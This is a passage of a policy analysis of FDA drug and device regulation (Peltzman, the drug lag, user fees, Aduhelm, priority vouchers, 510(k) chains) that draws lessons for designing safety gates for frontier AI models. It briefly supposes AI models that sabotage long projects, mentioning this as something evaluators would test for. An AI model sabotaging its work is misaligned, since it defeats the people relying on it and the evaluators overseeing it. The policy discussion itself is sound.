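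The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure how much of the fall in new drugs the law caused. In a 1973 study, he fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand, using measures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used the equation to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual average fell from 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

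He also checked whether the missing drugs would have been ineffective, in which case the fall in new drugs would have been a success. Judging by the opinions of hospitals, state drug panels and the American Medical Association's drug council, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, he found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and, by reducing competition, raised drug prices by $50 million a year. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

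The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Grabowski and colleagues were unconvinced because experts did not agree on which drugs were important, most academic lists showed a decline, and recently introduced drugs' share of drug sales had fallen from 20% to 5.5%.

The agency then argued that scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and that the number of new drugs was falling in England, France and Germany too. Others thought that safety science had advanced, so companies would have run longer and more expensive tests anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the decline would have happened even if the FDA had done nothing. He blamed thalidomide itself, which had made doctors wary of prescribing new drugs and companies wary of selling them.

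These objections seriously weaken Peltzman's estimate. His equation did not include the supply of discoveries or the cost of testing, so anything else that went wrong after 1962 would look like an effect of the law.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science and had experienced thalidomide more directly, but Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs companies discovered and introduced in each country per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

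| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something was reducing it in both countries, and something more was at work in America. To estimate the extra effect, Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate of 15% a year. Their equation was

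log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂,

where N is the number of new drugs and E is research spending about five years earlier. D is 0 through 1961 and 1 afterward, T₁ counts the years up to 1960, and T₂ counts the years since. The coefficient on D means that, beyond the British trend, the cost of a new drug rose by a factor of e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the calculation gave factors as low as 1.8. Even so, they concluded that the amendments had "at a minimum" doubled the cost, because they had deliberately counted the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. In fact Britain began safety reviews in 1963, and British companies designed many of their drugs with the American market in mind.

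The comparison with Britain is fragile because the British data begin only two years before the amendments. But after Britain started requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's, as one would expect if such gates are expensive. Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the entire fall in new drugs, but it probably caused a large part of the fall rather than all of it.

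Most of the added delay came from producing the evidence. According to rough figures from Grabowski and colleagues, the time from first research spending to sale grew from two and a half years in the mid-1950s to eight years in the early 1970s. The FDA's average review grew from seven months to 27, so faster reviews could have recovered at most 20 of the 66 added months.

The gates did not stop progress for good. Companies launched 53 new active substances in the United States in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), about as many as in the record years of the late 1950s. The modern count, however, includes biological drugs that the older one left out. Faster discovery has so far done little to shorten development. Many companies now design drug candidates with AI, yet Roland found that total development time in 2025 matched its longest point of the past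 decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrollment, and companies waited longer between trials.

### The drug lag, and the harm on each side

Patients in other countries got many drugs first, a delay critics called the "drug lag". *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 through 1971 and found nearly four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell's team at the University of Rochester later extended the comparison to March 1979 in nine areas of medicine. The team reported in the Cato Institute's *Rx* that the ratio was still three or four to one, and that of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first.

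The lag shrank but lasted a long time. *The drug lag*, a study of the years 1977 through 1987, found 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. Britain's average lead was 1.9 years, ranging by type of drug from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 for respiratory drugs. Proving that an antibiotic works within weeks is presumably easier than proving that a heart or lung drug helps over years.

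Some people died because of the wait for approval. Nitrazepam, a fairly safe sleeping pill, became available in the United States in 1971, five years later than in Britain. According to Econlib, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives in the meantime. The estimate covers a single drug, chosen in hindsight because its delay had turned out badly. A fair assessment would also include the lives saved by delaying drugs that turned out to be dangerous, which are hard to count because those deaths never happened. British patients suffered more toxic effects from new drugs than Americans did during the 1960s, simply because more new drugs were on sale in Britain.

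Peltzman compared the harm from delaying useful drugs with the benefit of using two more years of testing to prevent a disaster like thalidomide, and concluded that the harm was greater. The Cato Institute, which favors less regulation, calls the difference substantial. But his conclusion depends on how often such disasters would happen without the gate and how bad the worst of them would be, so a few rare catastrophes could reverse it.

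Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. He also thinks the usual calculations omit the risk that people waiting for a new drug to be approved will turn to unsafe or useless treatments that the FDA doesn't control.

The law also cost some drug companies more than others. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on research into new drugs fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced from 1966 through 1972. Companies that already had good drugs on sale faced fewer new competitors. New drugs that were approved also earned more, averaging $3.2 million a year in their first three years, up from $1.7 million before 1962. That may reflect better drugs, weaker competition or a larger market.

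### Racing through the same gates

Drug makers continued to race each other despite the gates. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) reports how quickly a second drug follows the first in its class, a group of drugs that work in the same way. It draws on a Tufts University review of 40 classes with 108 approvals, in which the first drug reached the market between 1998 and 2011. The median time that the first drug had the market to itself was 51% shorter for classes opened in 2005–2011 than for those opened in 1998–2004, according to two Applied Clinical Trials reports on the research, including *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015).

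Most developers of later drugs in a class did not wait to see whether the first would succeed. In the classes opened from 2005 through 2011, 90% of the later drugs had entered Phase 1 by the time the FDA approved the first, and 57% had reached Phase 3, according to figures published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The first drug approved was often not the first one started. DiMasi described the process as "a highly risky competitive race" that takes place before anyone knows whether a drug in the class will be approved.

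Changes in the FDA's speed can't easily explain the shrinking gap, because a faster review helps the first drug as well as the second. More likely, companies learned of promising biological targets and started work on them at about the same time. They could get ahead by starting trials sooner or enrolling patients faster, but they could not sell a drug without passing the final gate. The model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict something similar for a safety floor. Entry dates can't show whether close races tempted companies to cut corners in their trials.

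The minimum standard held largely because it applied to foreign companies too. A British or Swiss drug maker had to pass the same gates as an American one to sell in the United States. But companies could still choose where to launch first, and after 1962 a growing share of drugs discovered in the United States went on sale in Britain before they did at home, or were never sold at home. This shifted some of the risk of early use to patients abroad.

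Foreign competition is now also a factor in how strict the gates should be. Of the 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 went on sale only in China. In June 2026 the FDA proposed several ways to get drugs into human trials sooner, saying it wanted the United States to remain "the global standard for pharmaceutical innovation". According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies could save six to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs. In September the agency started a pilot program that pairs drug makers with research institutions for the same purpose (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The trade publication BioPharma Dive ran that report under the heading "China competition". If companies had been submitting unnecessary data, as the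 FDA says, submitting less saves time with little loss of safety. The FDA's actions also show that a country can face pressure to speed up its gates even when every seller in its market must pass them.

### What pays for the wait

A drug maker can afford years of trials because the law protects it from competition once the drug is approved. A patent runs for 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug on people. If development then takes ten years, about ten years remain when nobody else may sell the compound. American law can restore part of the patent time lost to trials and review. It also generally keeps generic copies off the market for at least five years after the FDA approves a new active ingredient, whether or not a patent still applies.

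These protections stop copies of a drug, but a rival with a different compound may still enter the same class, as the Tufts data show. The rival has to complete its own trials, so it can't wait for the leader to do the work and then sell at once.

An AI developer has no equivalent, so it would lose part of a short lead by waiting at a gate and get nothing in return.

Lawmakers could create a reward, for example by granting a period of exclusive sales to the first company that passes an AI gate. But raising the value of being first would give every company a stronger reason to hurry. Patents have the same drawback, because although they make it possible to pay for long trials, they also help explain why so many companies race toward the same class of drug. Rewarding all companies that pass, whatever order they finish in, would avoid this problem but be harder to finance.

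A fixed patent term also influences which drugs companies choose to develop. Suppose a drug for very ill cancer patients needs four years of trials because results come quickly, while a drug to prevent cancer needs 15. If both patents are filed when trials start, the first drug has 16 years of protected sales and the second has five, even if the second would save many more lives.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) tested this idea on cancer research, where trials are shorter for late-stage treatments than for early-stage treatments or prevention. They found that private investment is skewed toward projects with shorter trials.

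Budish and colleagues consider two possible reasons companies favor drugs with short trials: the patent term is fixed, and companies care too little about distant profits. Starting the period of protection at approval would address the first, but impatient companies would still prefer short trials. An AI developer has no patent term running out during testing, but when its lead is only a few months, a difference of weeks in how long two safety tests take could affect which kind of model it builds.

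## Drug review deadlines, user fees and accelerated approval

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, six months longer than in the early 1970s. Patients with AIDS and other fatal diseases were dying while applications waited, and companies were losing patent time. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under this law the FDA collects fees from drug companies, uses them to hire reviewers, and in return accepts target dates for its decisions.

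### Buying a faster review

The FDA eventually promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can exceed the target because the FDA can meet its deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a letter listing the application's faults. If the company fixes them and reapplies, a new review period begins.

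In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application with new clinical data, going by the totals in FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Most of the fee money comes from annual charges on drugs already on sale. Fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on drug review, and taxpayers covered the rest.

An agency that depends on fees from the companies it judges might hesitate to reject their drugs. The law reduces that risk in several ways. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. A formula sets each year's total fees before the FDA divides them among companies, so approving more drugs doesn't raise the total. Congress must keep public spending on drug review above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation.

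Industry influences the FDA mainly through the renewal of the user-fee law. Every five years, the agency discusses with companies what improvements the next round of fees should pay for. BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, notes that the current law expires on September 30, 2027, and that the FDA could no longer collect fees if Congress didn't renew it. At 2025 levels, losing the fees would leave less than a quarter of the drug-review budget. No law requires the FDA to meet its target dates, but the risk of losing this money gives it good reason to do so.

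BIO credits the fee system with largely eliminating the drug lag and says the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. But BIO's members benefit from fast reviews, and the lag had begun to shrink before 1992. Still, companies have repeatedly supported a law that charges them over a billion dollars a year, which suggests they value the time it saves.

Funding alone doesn't keep a regulator staffed. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute. That year the agency's drug center filled only one of the four reviewer posts it created for its growing workload, and the FDA collected about $98 million more in fees than it spent. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau (2026). An AI evaluator could have the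 same trouble even with a generous budget, because it would compete with AI companies for specialists.

### What a deadline does to decisions

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested whether the target dates affected the quality of decisions. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

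| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few approved drugs have these problems. The data suggest that deadlines did harm, but the amount of harm is very uncertain.

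The pattern could also arise because reviewers settle easy cases early and spend all the available time on hard ones. The drugs they approve near a deadline would then be riskier even if the deadline had no effect. But the hardest cases should run past the deadline, and those drugs were in the comparison group, which makes this explanation less convincing.

FDA staff challenged the study in the same journal, writing that some of the data were wrong and that the association did not hold up in the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data, repeated the analysis and replied that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. The dispute showed that a result based on so few withdrawals can depend heavily on how a handful of drugs are classified.

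Philipson and Sun estimated that faster drug review was worth $18–31 billion to patients and companies together, and that the cost of reduced safety was at most $5.6–16.6 billion. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) also found that the benefits outweighed the harm. Patients gained because they received useful drugs sooner, and companies gained because they could sell them for longer under patent.

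The safety estimate depends heavily on one drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case is valued at more than about $190,000, a low figure given that many of the patients died, the harm from Vioxx alone would exceed $16.6 billion. But the review deadline contributed to this harm only if a longer review would have uncovered the danger. Much of the evidence about Vioxx came from later and longer trials, so a few more months spent reviewing the original application might not have revealed it.

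Faster review could have been worthwhile overall even if deadlines made some decisions worse. The 1992 law gave the FDA more reviewers as well as target dates, and extra reviewers can shorten the wait without reducing the care each drug gets. Philipson and Sun estimated the combined effect of both changes, whereas Carpenter and colleagues looked at decisions made under the most time pressure. A government that set similar deadlines for an AI gate without hiring enough evaluators would put them under time pressure and gain little of the benefit.

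### Accelerated approval and Aduhelm

The FDA can also save time by asking for less evidence before approval. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. For example, a cancer trial can show within months that a drug shrinks tumors, but may need years to show that patients live longer. The company has to run further trials after approval to confirm the benefit.

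Accelerated approval can save lives when the indirect measure it relies on is a good predictor of benefit to patients, as it was for early HIV drugs. It also gives the company a reason to delay the confirming trial, since the company is already selling the drug and could lose approval if the result is bad.

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm severely tested the bargain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. A later analysis of fuller data found that patients on a high dose declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but it found no benefit in the other. The drug reliably cleared amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers consider a cause of the disease.

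FDA reviewers seemed to favor approving Biogen's aducanumab in documents released on November 4, 2020, according to a timeline in Drug Discovery and Development. Two days later, the agency's outside advisers disagreed. Gutis (2020) reported in *Aducanumab Setback* that the panel "overwhelmingly" said Biogen had failed to prove the drug effective. Ten of the 11 members voted no on the main question, whether the favorable trial could serve as primary evidence, and one was uncertain.

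On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway. It switched to accelerated approval, on the grounds that reducing plaques was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. RAPS noted that the advisers had not discussed this route at their November meeting. Three of them resigned, according to Medical Xpress' *Three FDA advisers quit over agency approval of aduhelm* (2021). Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug, which could cause brain swelling.

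The FDA gave Biogen until early 2030 to report the result of a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm, but never received one. On January 31, 2024, Biogen announced that it was dropping Aduhelm to put more resources into Leqembi, a newer drug, as Medical Xpress' *Biogen pulls controversial Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm* (2024) reported. Participants could stay in the trial only until May 1, and other patients could get the drug until November 1, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Aducanumab Resources*.

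The FDA's reasoning about plaques had some basis. Leqembi also clears amyloid, and a large trial showed that it modestly slowed decline, which led the FDA to approve it fully in 2023. But a measure that predicts benefit for one drug may not do so for another, and nobody will now learn whether it did for Aduhelm. The agency had moved to an easier test after the evidence for Aduhelm failed a harder one. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Adieu, Aduhelm* (2024) reports that members of Congress looked into the FDA's review of the drug and its relationship with Biogen.

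Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirming trial under way before approval. The agency must set the trial's conditions by the time it approves the drug, and the company must report on progress every 180 days. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company neglects it. The old procedure could take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirming trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023.

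Most safety tests for AI are also indirect measures. Evaluators want to know whether a model will do serious harm when millions of people use it, but they observe how it behaves during a few weeks of artificial tasks. A gate for AI would therefore resemble accelerated approval even if lawmakers modeled it on ordinary approval, and developers would need to keep testing their models after release.

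### Decisions in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, which aims to review a few drugs in one to two months, compared with at least six months under the agency's other priority programs. To qualify, a drug has to serve one of five national priorities, which include treating a large unmet need, moving production to the United States and reducing prices. Companies submit parts of the application early, and a council that includes senior officials discusses the reviewers' findings. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

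By mid-January 2026, FDA reviewers had pushed back scheduled decisions on four drugs, out of at least seven whose reviews had begun. One was Tzield, a diabetes drug from the French company Sanofi. Reuters saw internal documents showing that the FDA delayed its decision by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death that the agency attributed to the treatment. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called it "a very good sign" that the agency was willing to wait. When the FDA awarded the first vouchers, it had reserved the right to extend a review whenever its scientists thought it appropriate.

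The FDA refused another delayed drug, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, which treats a rare disease that causes extreme sensitivity to sunlight. In trials the drug lowered the level of the substance that causes the disease, but the FDA found no demonstrated link between that change and benefit to patients, according to Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Issues CRL for Disc Rare Disease Drug, Despite National Priority Voucher*. The decision took four months, and BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers* points out that it relied on information the agency already had when it awarded the voucher. This hurried review rejected weak indirect evidence of the general kind that an unhurried review had accepted for Aduhelm, so speed alone evidently doesn't determine how strict a gate is.

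The program has helped some patients. One early success was a Johnson & Johnson drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which had cut deaths by 54% in a large trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. When the evidence is that clear, further months of review serve little purpose and keep patients waiting for a treatment that could extend their lives.

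Unnamed FDA officials told AP that the program might be illegal and that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps, according to RAPS's summary. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. It had awarded none since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the program and that career scientists were again managing the timelines of the nine drugs still under review. The health department says the pilot is continuing. Most of the approvals are less than a year old, so it is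 too early to tell whether the faster decisions led to more safety problems.

Critics also suspected that the administration was rewarding companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as offering lower prices. The danger of such favoritism would be greater at an AI gate, because eight months is a modest part of the decade or so that a drug takes to develop but longer than the lead many AI developers have over their rivals. An official who could choose which model got a fast review could decide which developer got ahead, and could ask for favors unrelated to safety in return. If AI models could get fast reviews at all, the criteria would need to be published and based on risk, and every developer that met them would have to qualify.

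### Designing a review clock

Lawmakers who set a review deadline have to decide what happens if the agency doesn't respond in time. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object by the deadline. Companies now need the FDA's approval to sell a drug, but they may begin testing it on people if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. This is sensible because a first trial involves few people and the FDA can stop it at any time, whereas a drug on sale may reach millions. An AI law could likewise let a developer give a few hundred vetted testers access to a model if the regulator doesn't object in time, but require explicit approval before anyone publishes the model's weights.

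The choice matters most when evaluators are overloaded. Suppose they can examine 10 models a quarter and developers submit 12. If silence means approval, two models a quarter go through unexamined, and developers can increase that number by submitting at the same time or by sending evaluators more documents than they can read. If silence means refusal, the queue grows by two models a quarter. After two years, 16 models are waiting, and a new one waits nearly five months for review. By then its developer may have finished the next generation. A government could therefore slow AI considerably without intending to, just by underfunding the evaluators.

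The FDA's target dates are a compromise, because missing one neither approves nor rejects the drug. They work as long as the agency has another reason to finish on time, and it does, because it needs its user fees renewed. An AI evaluator might instead have to publish an explanation for each missed deadline, or allow a limited release until it finished its review.

A review clock also needs rules for when it stops. The European Medicines Agency generally has 210 days to assess a drug, but it doesn't count the time a company spends answering questions. Without such a rule, a company could use up the review time by answering slowly. For AI, the clock could start once evaluators have full access to the final model, stop while the developer answers questions, and restart if the developer changes the model significantly. The reviewing agency could abuse these pauses by asking trivial questions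 to appear to meet its deadline, so it should publish the total time, including pauses, as well as the official time.

Carpenter and colleagues' results are a reason to let evaluators extend a deadline briefly if they explain why. Without this option, evaluators may have to either approve a system despite their doubts or refuse it without being able to justify the decision. The same flexibility let FDA reviewers look further into the death linked to Tzield.

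AI evaluators need more slack in their schedule than drug reviewers do. A drug company finishes its trials before the FDA's review clock starts, so a shorter review mostly leaves less time to study existing results. AI evaluators often produce much of the evidence during the review. If it takes six weeks to test whether a model sabotages long projects, a 30-day limit rules out the test.

A pass can be provisional and carry an expiry date. Aduhelm's approval had none, so it would have lasted until Biogen gave up the drug or the FDA went through the process of withdrawing approval. With an expiry date, permission ends automatically unless the developer produces the promised evidence, so the developer no longer gains by delaying. The date has to come early in a product's commercial life. Nine years was too long for Aduhelm, and if a new AI model appears every four months, even a one-year pass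 would expire after most customers had moved on.

Expiry works only if someone can withdraw the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access within minutes, but it can't recall published weights or undo its staff's use of the model to build a successor. Provisional passes are therefore better suited to public access through a company's own service than to open-weight release or internal deployment.

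## Medical devices: what approval costs do to small firms and first entrants

In 1976 Congress gave the FDA the power to review medical devices, from contact lenses to artificial hips, before companies sell them. The rules are much stricter for some devices than for others, and the FDA has sometimes moved a whole type of device from one set of rules to another. Economists have used these differences to measure how gates affect competition.

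### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Moderate-risk Class II devices usually take the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. High-risk Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. New kinds of device that have no predicate but pose only low or moderate risk can take a less common route called De Novo.

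| Route | Fee | Fee for small companies | Target for the FDA's own review time | Devices authorized, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days | 1,669 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days | 14 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days | 23 |

The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply until September 2027. The targets come from FDA's *CDRH Annual Report* (2025), and the counts come from an analysis by the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive (2026) reported. For all of 2025, the consultancy Emergo by UL counted 3,238 clearances through the 510(k) route and 41 premarket approvals.

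Companies wait much longer than the targets suggest. In the first half of 2026, the average wait was 156 days for a 510(k) and 599 days for premarket approval, though a few very slow cases raised the second figure. The targets leave out the time a company spends answering questions. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that, for applications from fiscal year 2023, the agency missed its target for total time to a decision on premarket approvals but met all its other completed review targets.

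The FDA's fees are a tiny part of what a gate costs a company. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which put the average cost at $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval. Today's full fee for premarket approval is less than 1% of that $75 million. The FDA plans further fee reductions and waivers for small American companies, but these can't make much difference to a company that has to fund clinical trials and pay its staff while it waits for approval.

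### The first device waits longest

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first high-risk device in each category with the devices that followed it. Her data covered 847 approvals in 249 categories from 1977 through 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). First entrants spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for them and 21 for later devices. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay to be at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants.

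Stern found that the novelty of a technology explained little of the delay. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, had been on the market since 1983. From 1998 the FDA put some modified versions in a new category, and these again took longer to approve, although reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The delay seems to have occurred because neither the company nor the agency knew what evidence the new category required.

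Reviews became faster after the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see. An earlier version of Stern's study, described in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, looked at guidelines for nine devices and found that later entrants' approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that improvement might have come anyway, because an agency tends to write guidelines once it understands a device. But the defibrillator case suggests that experience with a device isn't enough to speed up reviews without clear requirements.

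Small companies were less likely to go first. In the earlier version, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. This fits the idea that they couldn't afford the extra wait, though they may also have lacked the money to invent a new kind of high-risk device. Small companies account for a much larger share of first entrants in drugs than in devices, so lack of money alone doesn't seem to keep them from going first.

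### What happened under lighter rules

Rogers studied cases in which the FDA relaxed the rules for established types of device. In 12 cases the agency moved a type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, as it did with daily-wear soft contact lenses. It moved a larger group of types from Class II to Class I, so companies no longer needed its clearance. Rogers compared each type before and after the change with similar types whose rules had stayed the same. He repeated the comparison with devices for similar ailments and with devices that the FDA did not move until later.

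After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices increased by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison. The number of companies applying to sell a device for the first time rose by 600%, from one per device type every ten years to one about every 17 months. New devices increased by roughly 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among the most experienced. To check that large companies weren't just creating subsidiaries, Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

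The prices of procedures using the devices and the number of serious injuries hardly changed after these moves, at least by the usual statistical tests. But the study covered only 12 device types, so it could have missed real harm, and Rogers's preferred comparison did suggest an increase in hospitalizations.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, but prices fell by 32%. That estimate depends on an AI model's judgment of which devices belong to which medical procedures, and the fall was about 13% when Rogers used human coders' judgments instead. Hospitalizations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%, which is surprising because the rule change removed a safety review.

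Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to lawsuits. A company whose device had FDA clearance could often cite the clearance as a defense in court, but lost that defense when the FDA stopped reviewing the device. Large companies, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones, which could escape large claims through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, and the devices' safety didn't change. This supports part of Sacks's objection to an approval process for AI that would supersede product liability. A law could avoid the problem by stating that passing a gate is no defense in court. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry insurance.

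These results don't show that dangerous new products are safe without a gate, because the FDA chose device types it already considered less risky. Rogers also found that safety outcomes were better for older types. For moves from Class III to Class II, he estimates more severe harm among types introduced less than about 30 years earlier and less among older ones. That age is very uncertain because there were so few cases, but every frontier model is far younger.

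Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American device rules with Europe's looser ones and judged testing more favorably. In their model, American requirements were indistinguishable from the level with the greatest total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing. They studied high-risk heart devices, and doctors learned something useful about these from the trials. The two studies are compatible if strict review is justified while a technology is new but becomes wasteful once people know how it fails.

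### Fewer racers or stronger leaders

Large companies can even gain from a gate. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) studied how FDA drug rules affected American companies with research budgets of different sizes, using Britain as the comparison, much as Grabowski and colleagues had. Small companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest apparently benefited overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. Industry-wide averages, such as the doubled cost of a new drug, do not show this difference.

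A longer review for the first entrant weakens a race because it reduces the reward for being first. Suppose an AI company applies three months before its rival. If the rival's review takes three months and the leader's takes a third longer, the leader's advantage shrinks to two months. The leader then has less reason to skimp on safety to get ahead. But the same delay would penalize a company that tried a new and safer kind of model, and encourage others to wait until someone else had worked out how to satisfy the evaluators.

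Clear guidelines published in advance would help small companies, but they would also restore some of the reward for being first. They are still better than unclear ones. If a government wants developers to wait longer, it can openly set a waiting period for everyone, which will harm newcomers less than leaving them to guess which evidence it wants.

A gate could also weaken the race by reducing the number of racers, which usually lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the device studies suggest that small and inexperienced companies would drop out first, while Amodei worries about a race among the largest. Three companies are enough for a dangerous race in Gan's model, so losing the smaller developers would do little for safety if the leaders kept racing, and it would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

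The waiting time itself favors the leaders. A start-up with enough money for 18 months uses up a sixth of that money during a three-month review, while an established company can fund itself from sales of its existing models. Ryan Zimmerman, an analyst at BTIG, said of devices that the time to approval matters especially to smaller companies because it affects how long their capital lasts. Leaders also benefit from experience, since a company that has taken several models through a gate knows what evaluators expect. A compute threshold like Amodei's would exempt most small developers at first, but a developer that grew past the threshold would go through its first review while competing with experienced rivals.

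### How small changes add up

The 510(k) route keeps costs down by letting a company rely on what the FDA already knows about an older device. Its weakness is that the older device may have reached the market the same way. Suppose reviewers accept a new hip implant as equivalent if its yearly failure rate is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the older implant's. If the first implant fails at 1% a year and each successor uses the full allowance, the tenth successor fails at 3%, and reviewers accept it because they never compare it with the first. Real reviews don't use a rule this simple, and companies often don't have the failure rates, which makes the drift harder to notice.

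Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced such a chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). They found 95 devices in the ancestry of DePuy's ASR, an implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal socket. Wear between metal surfaces can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue, and the patient may need a second operation to replace the implant. Across the 510(k) system, many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor results. A device can also claim equivalence to parts of several predecessors, so a new combination can reach patients without anyone having tested those parts together.

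Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval, but new versions could use the 510(k) route because the FDA had never demanded full applications for many types of device already on sale in 1976. The FDA (2004) received a 510(k) application for another company's metal-on-metal hip on November 29 and cleared it 22 days later.

According to RAPS, Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed how often the ASR hip needed replacing. In Australia's national registry of joint operations, the difference from conventional hips was evident after nine months and then grew much larger. A trial with enough patients to detect it wouldn't have needed to run for decades. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that on May 6, 2011, when many patients already had metal-on-metal hips, the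 FDA ordered the makers to study them.

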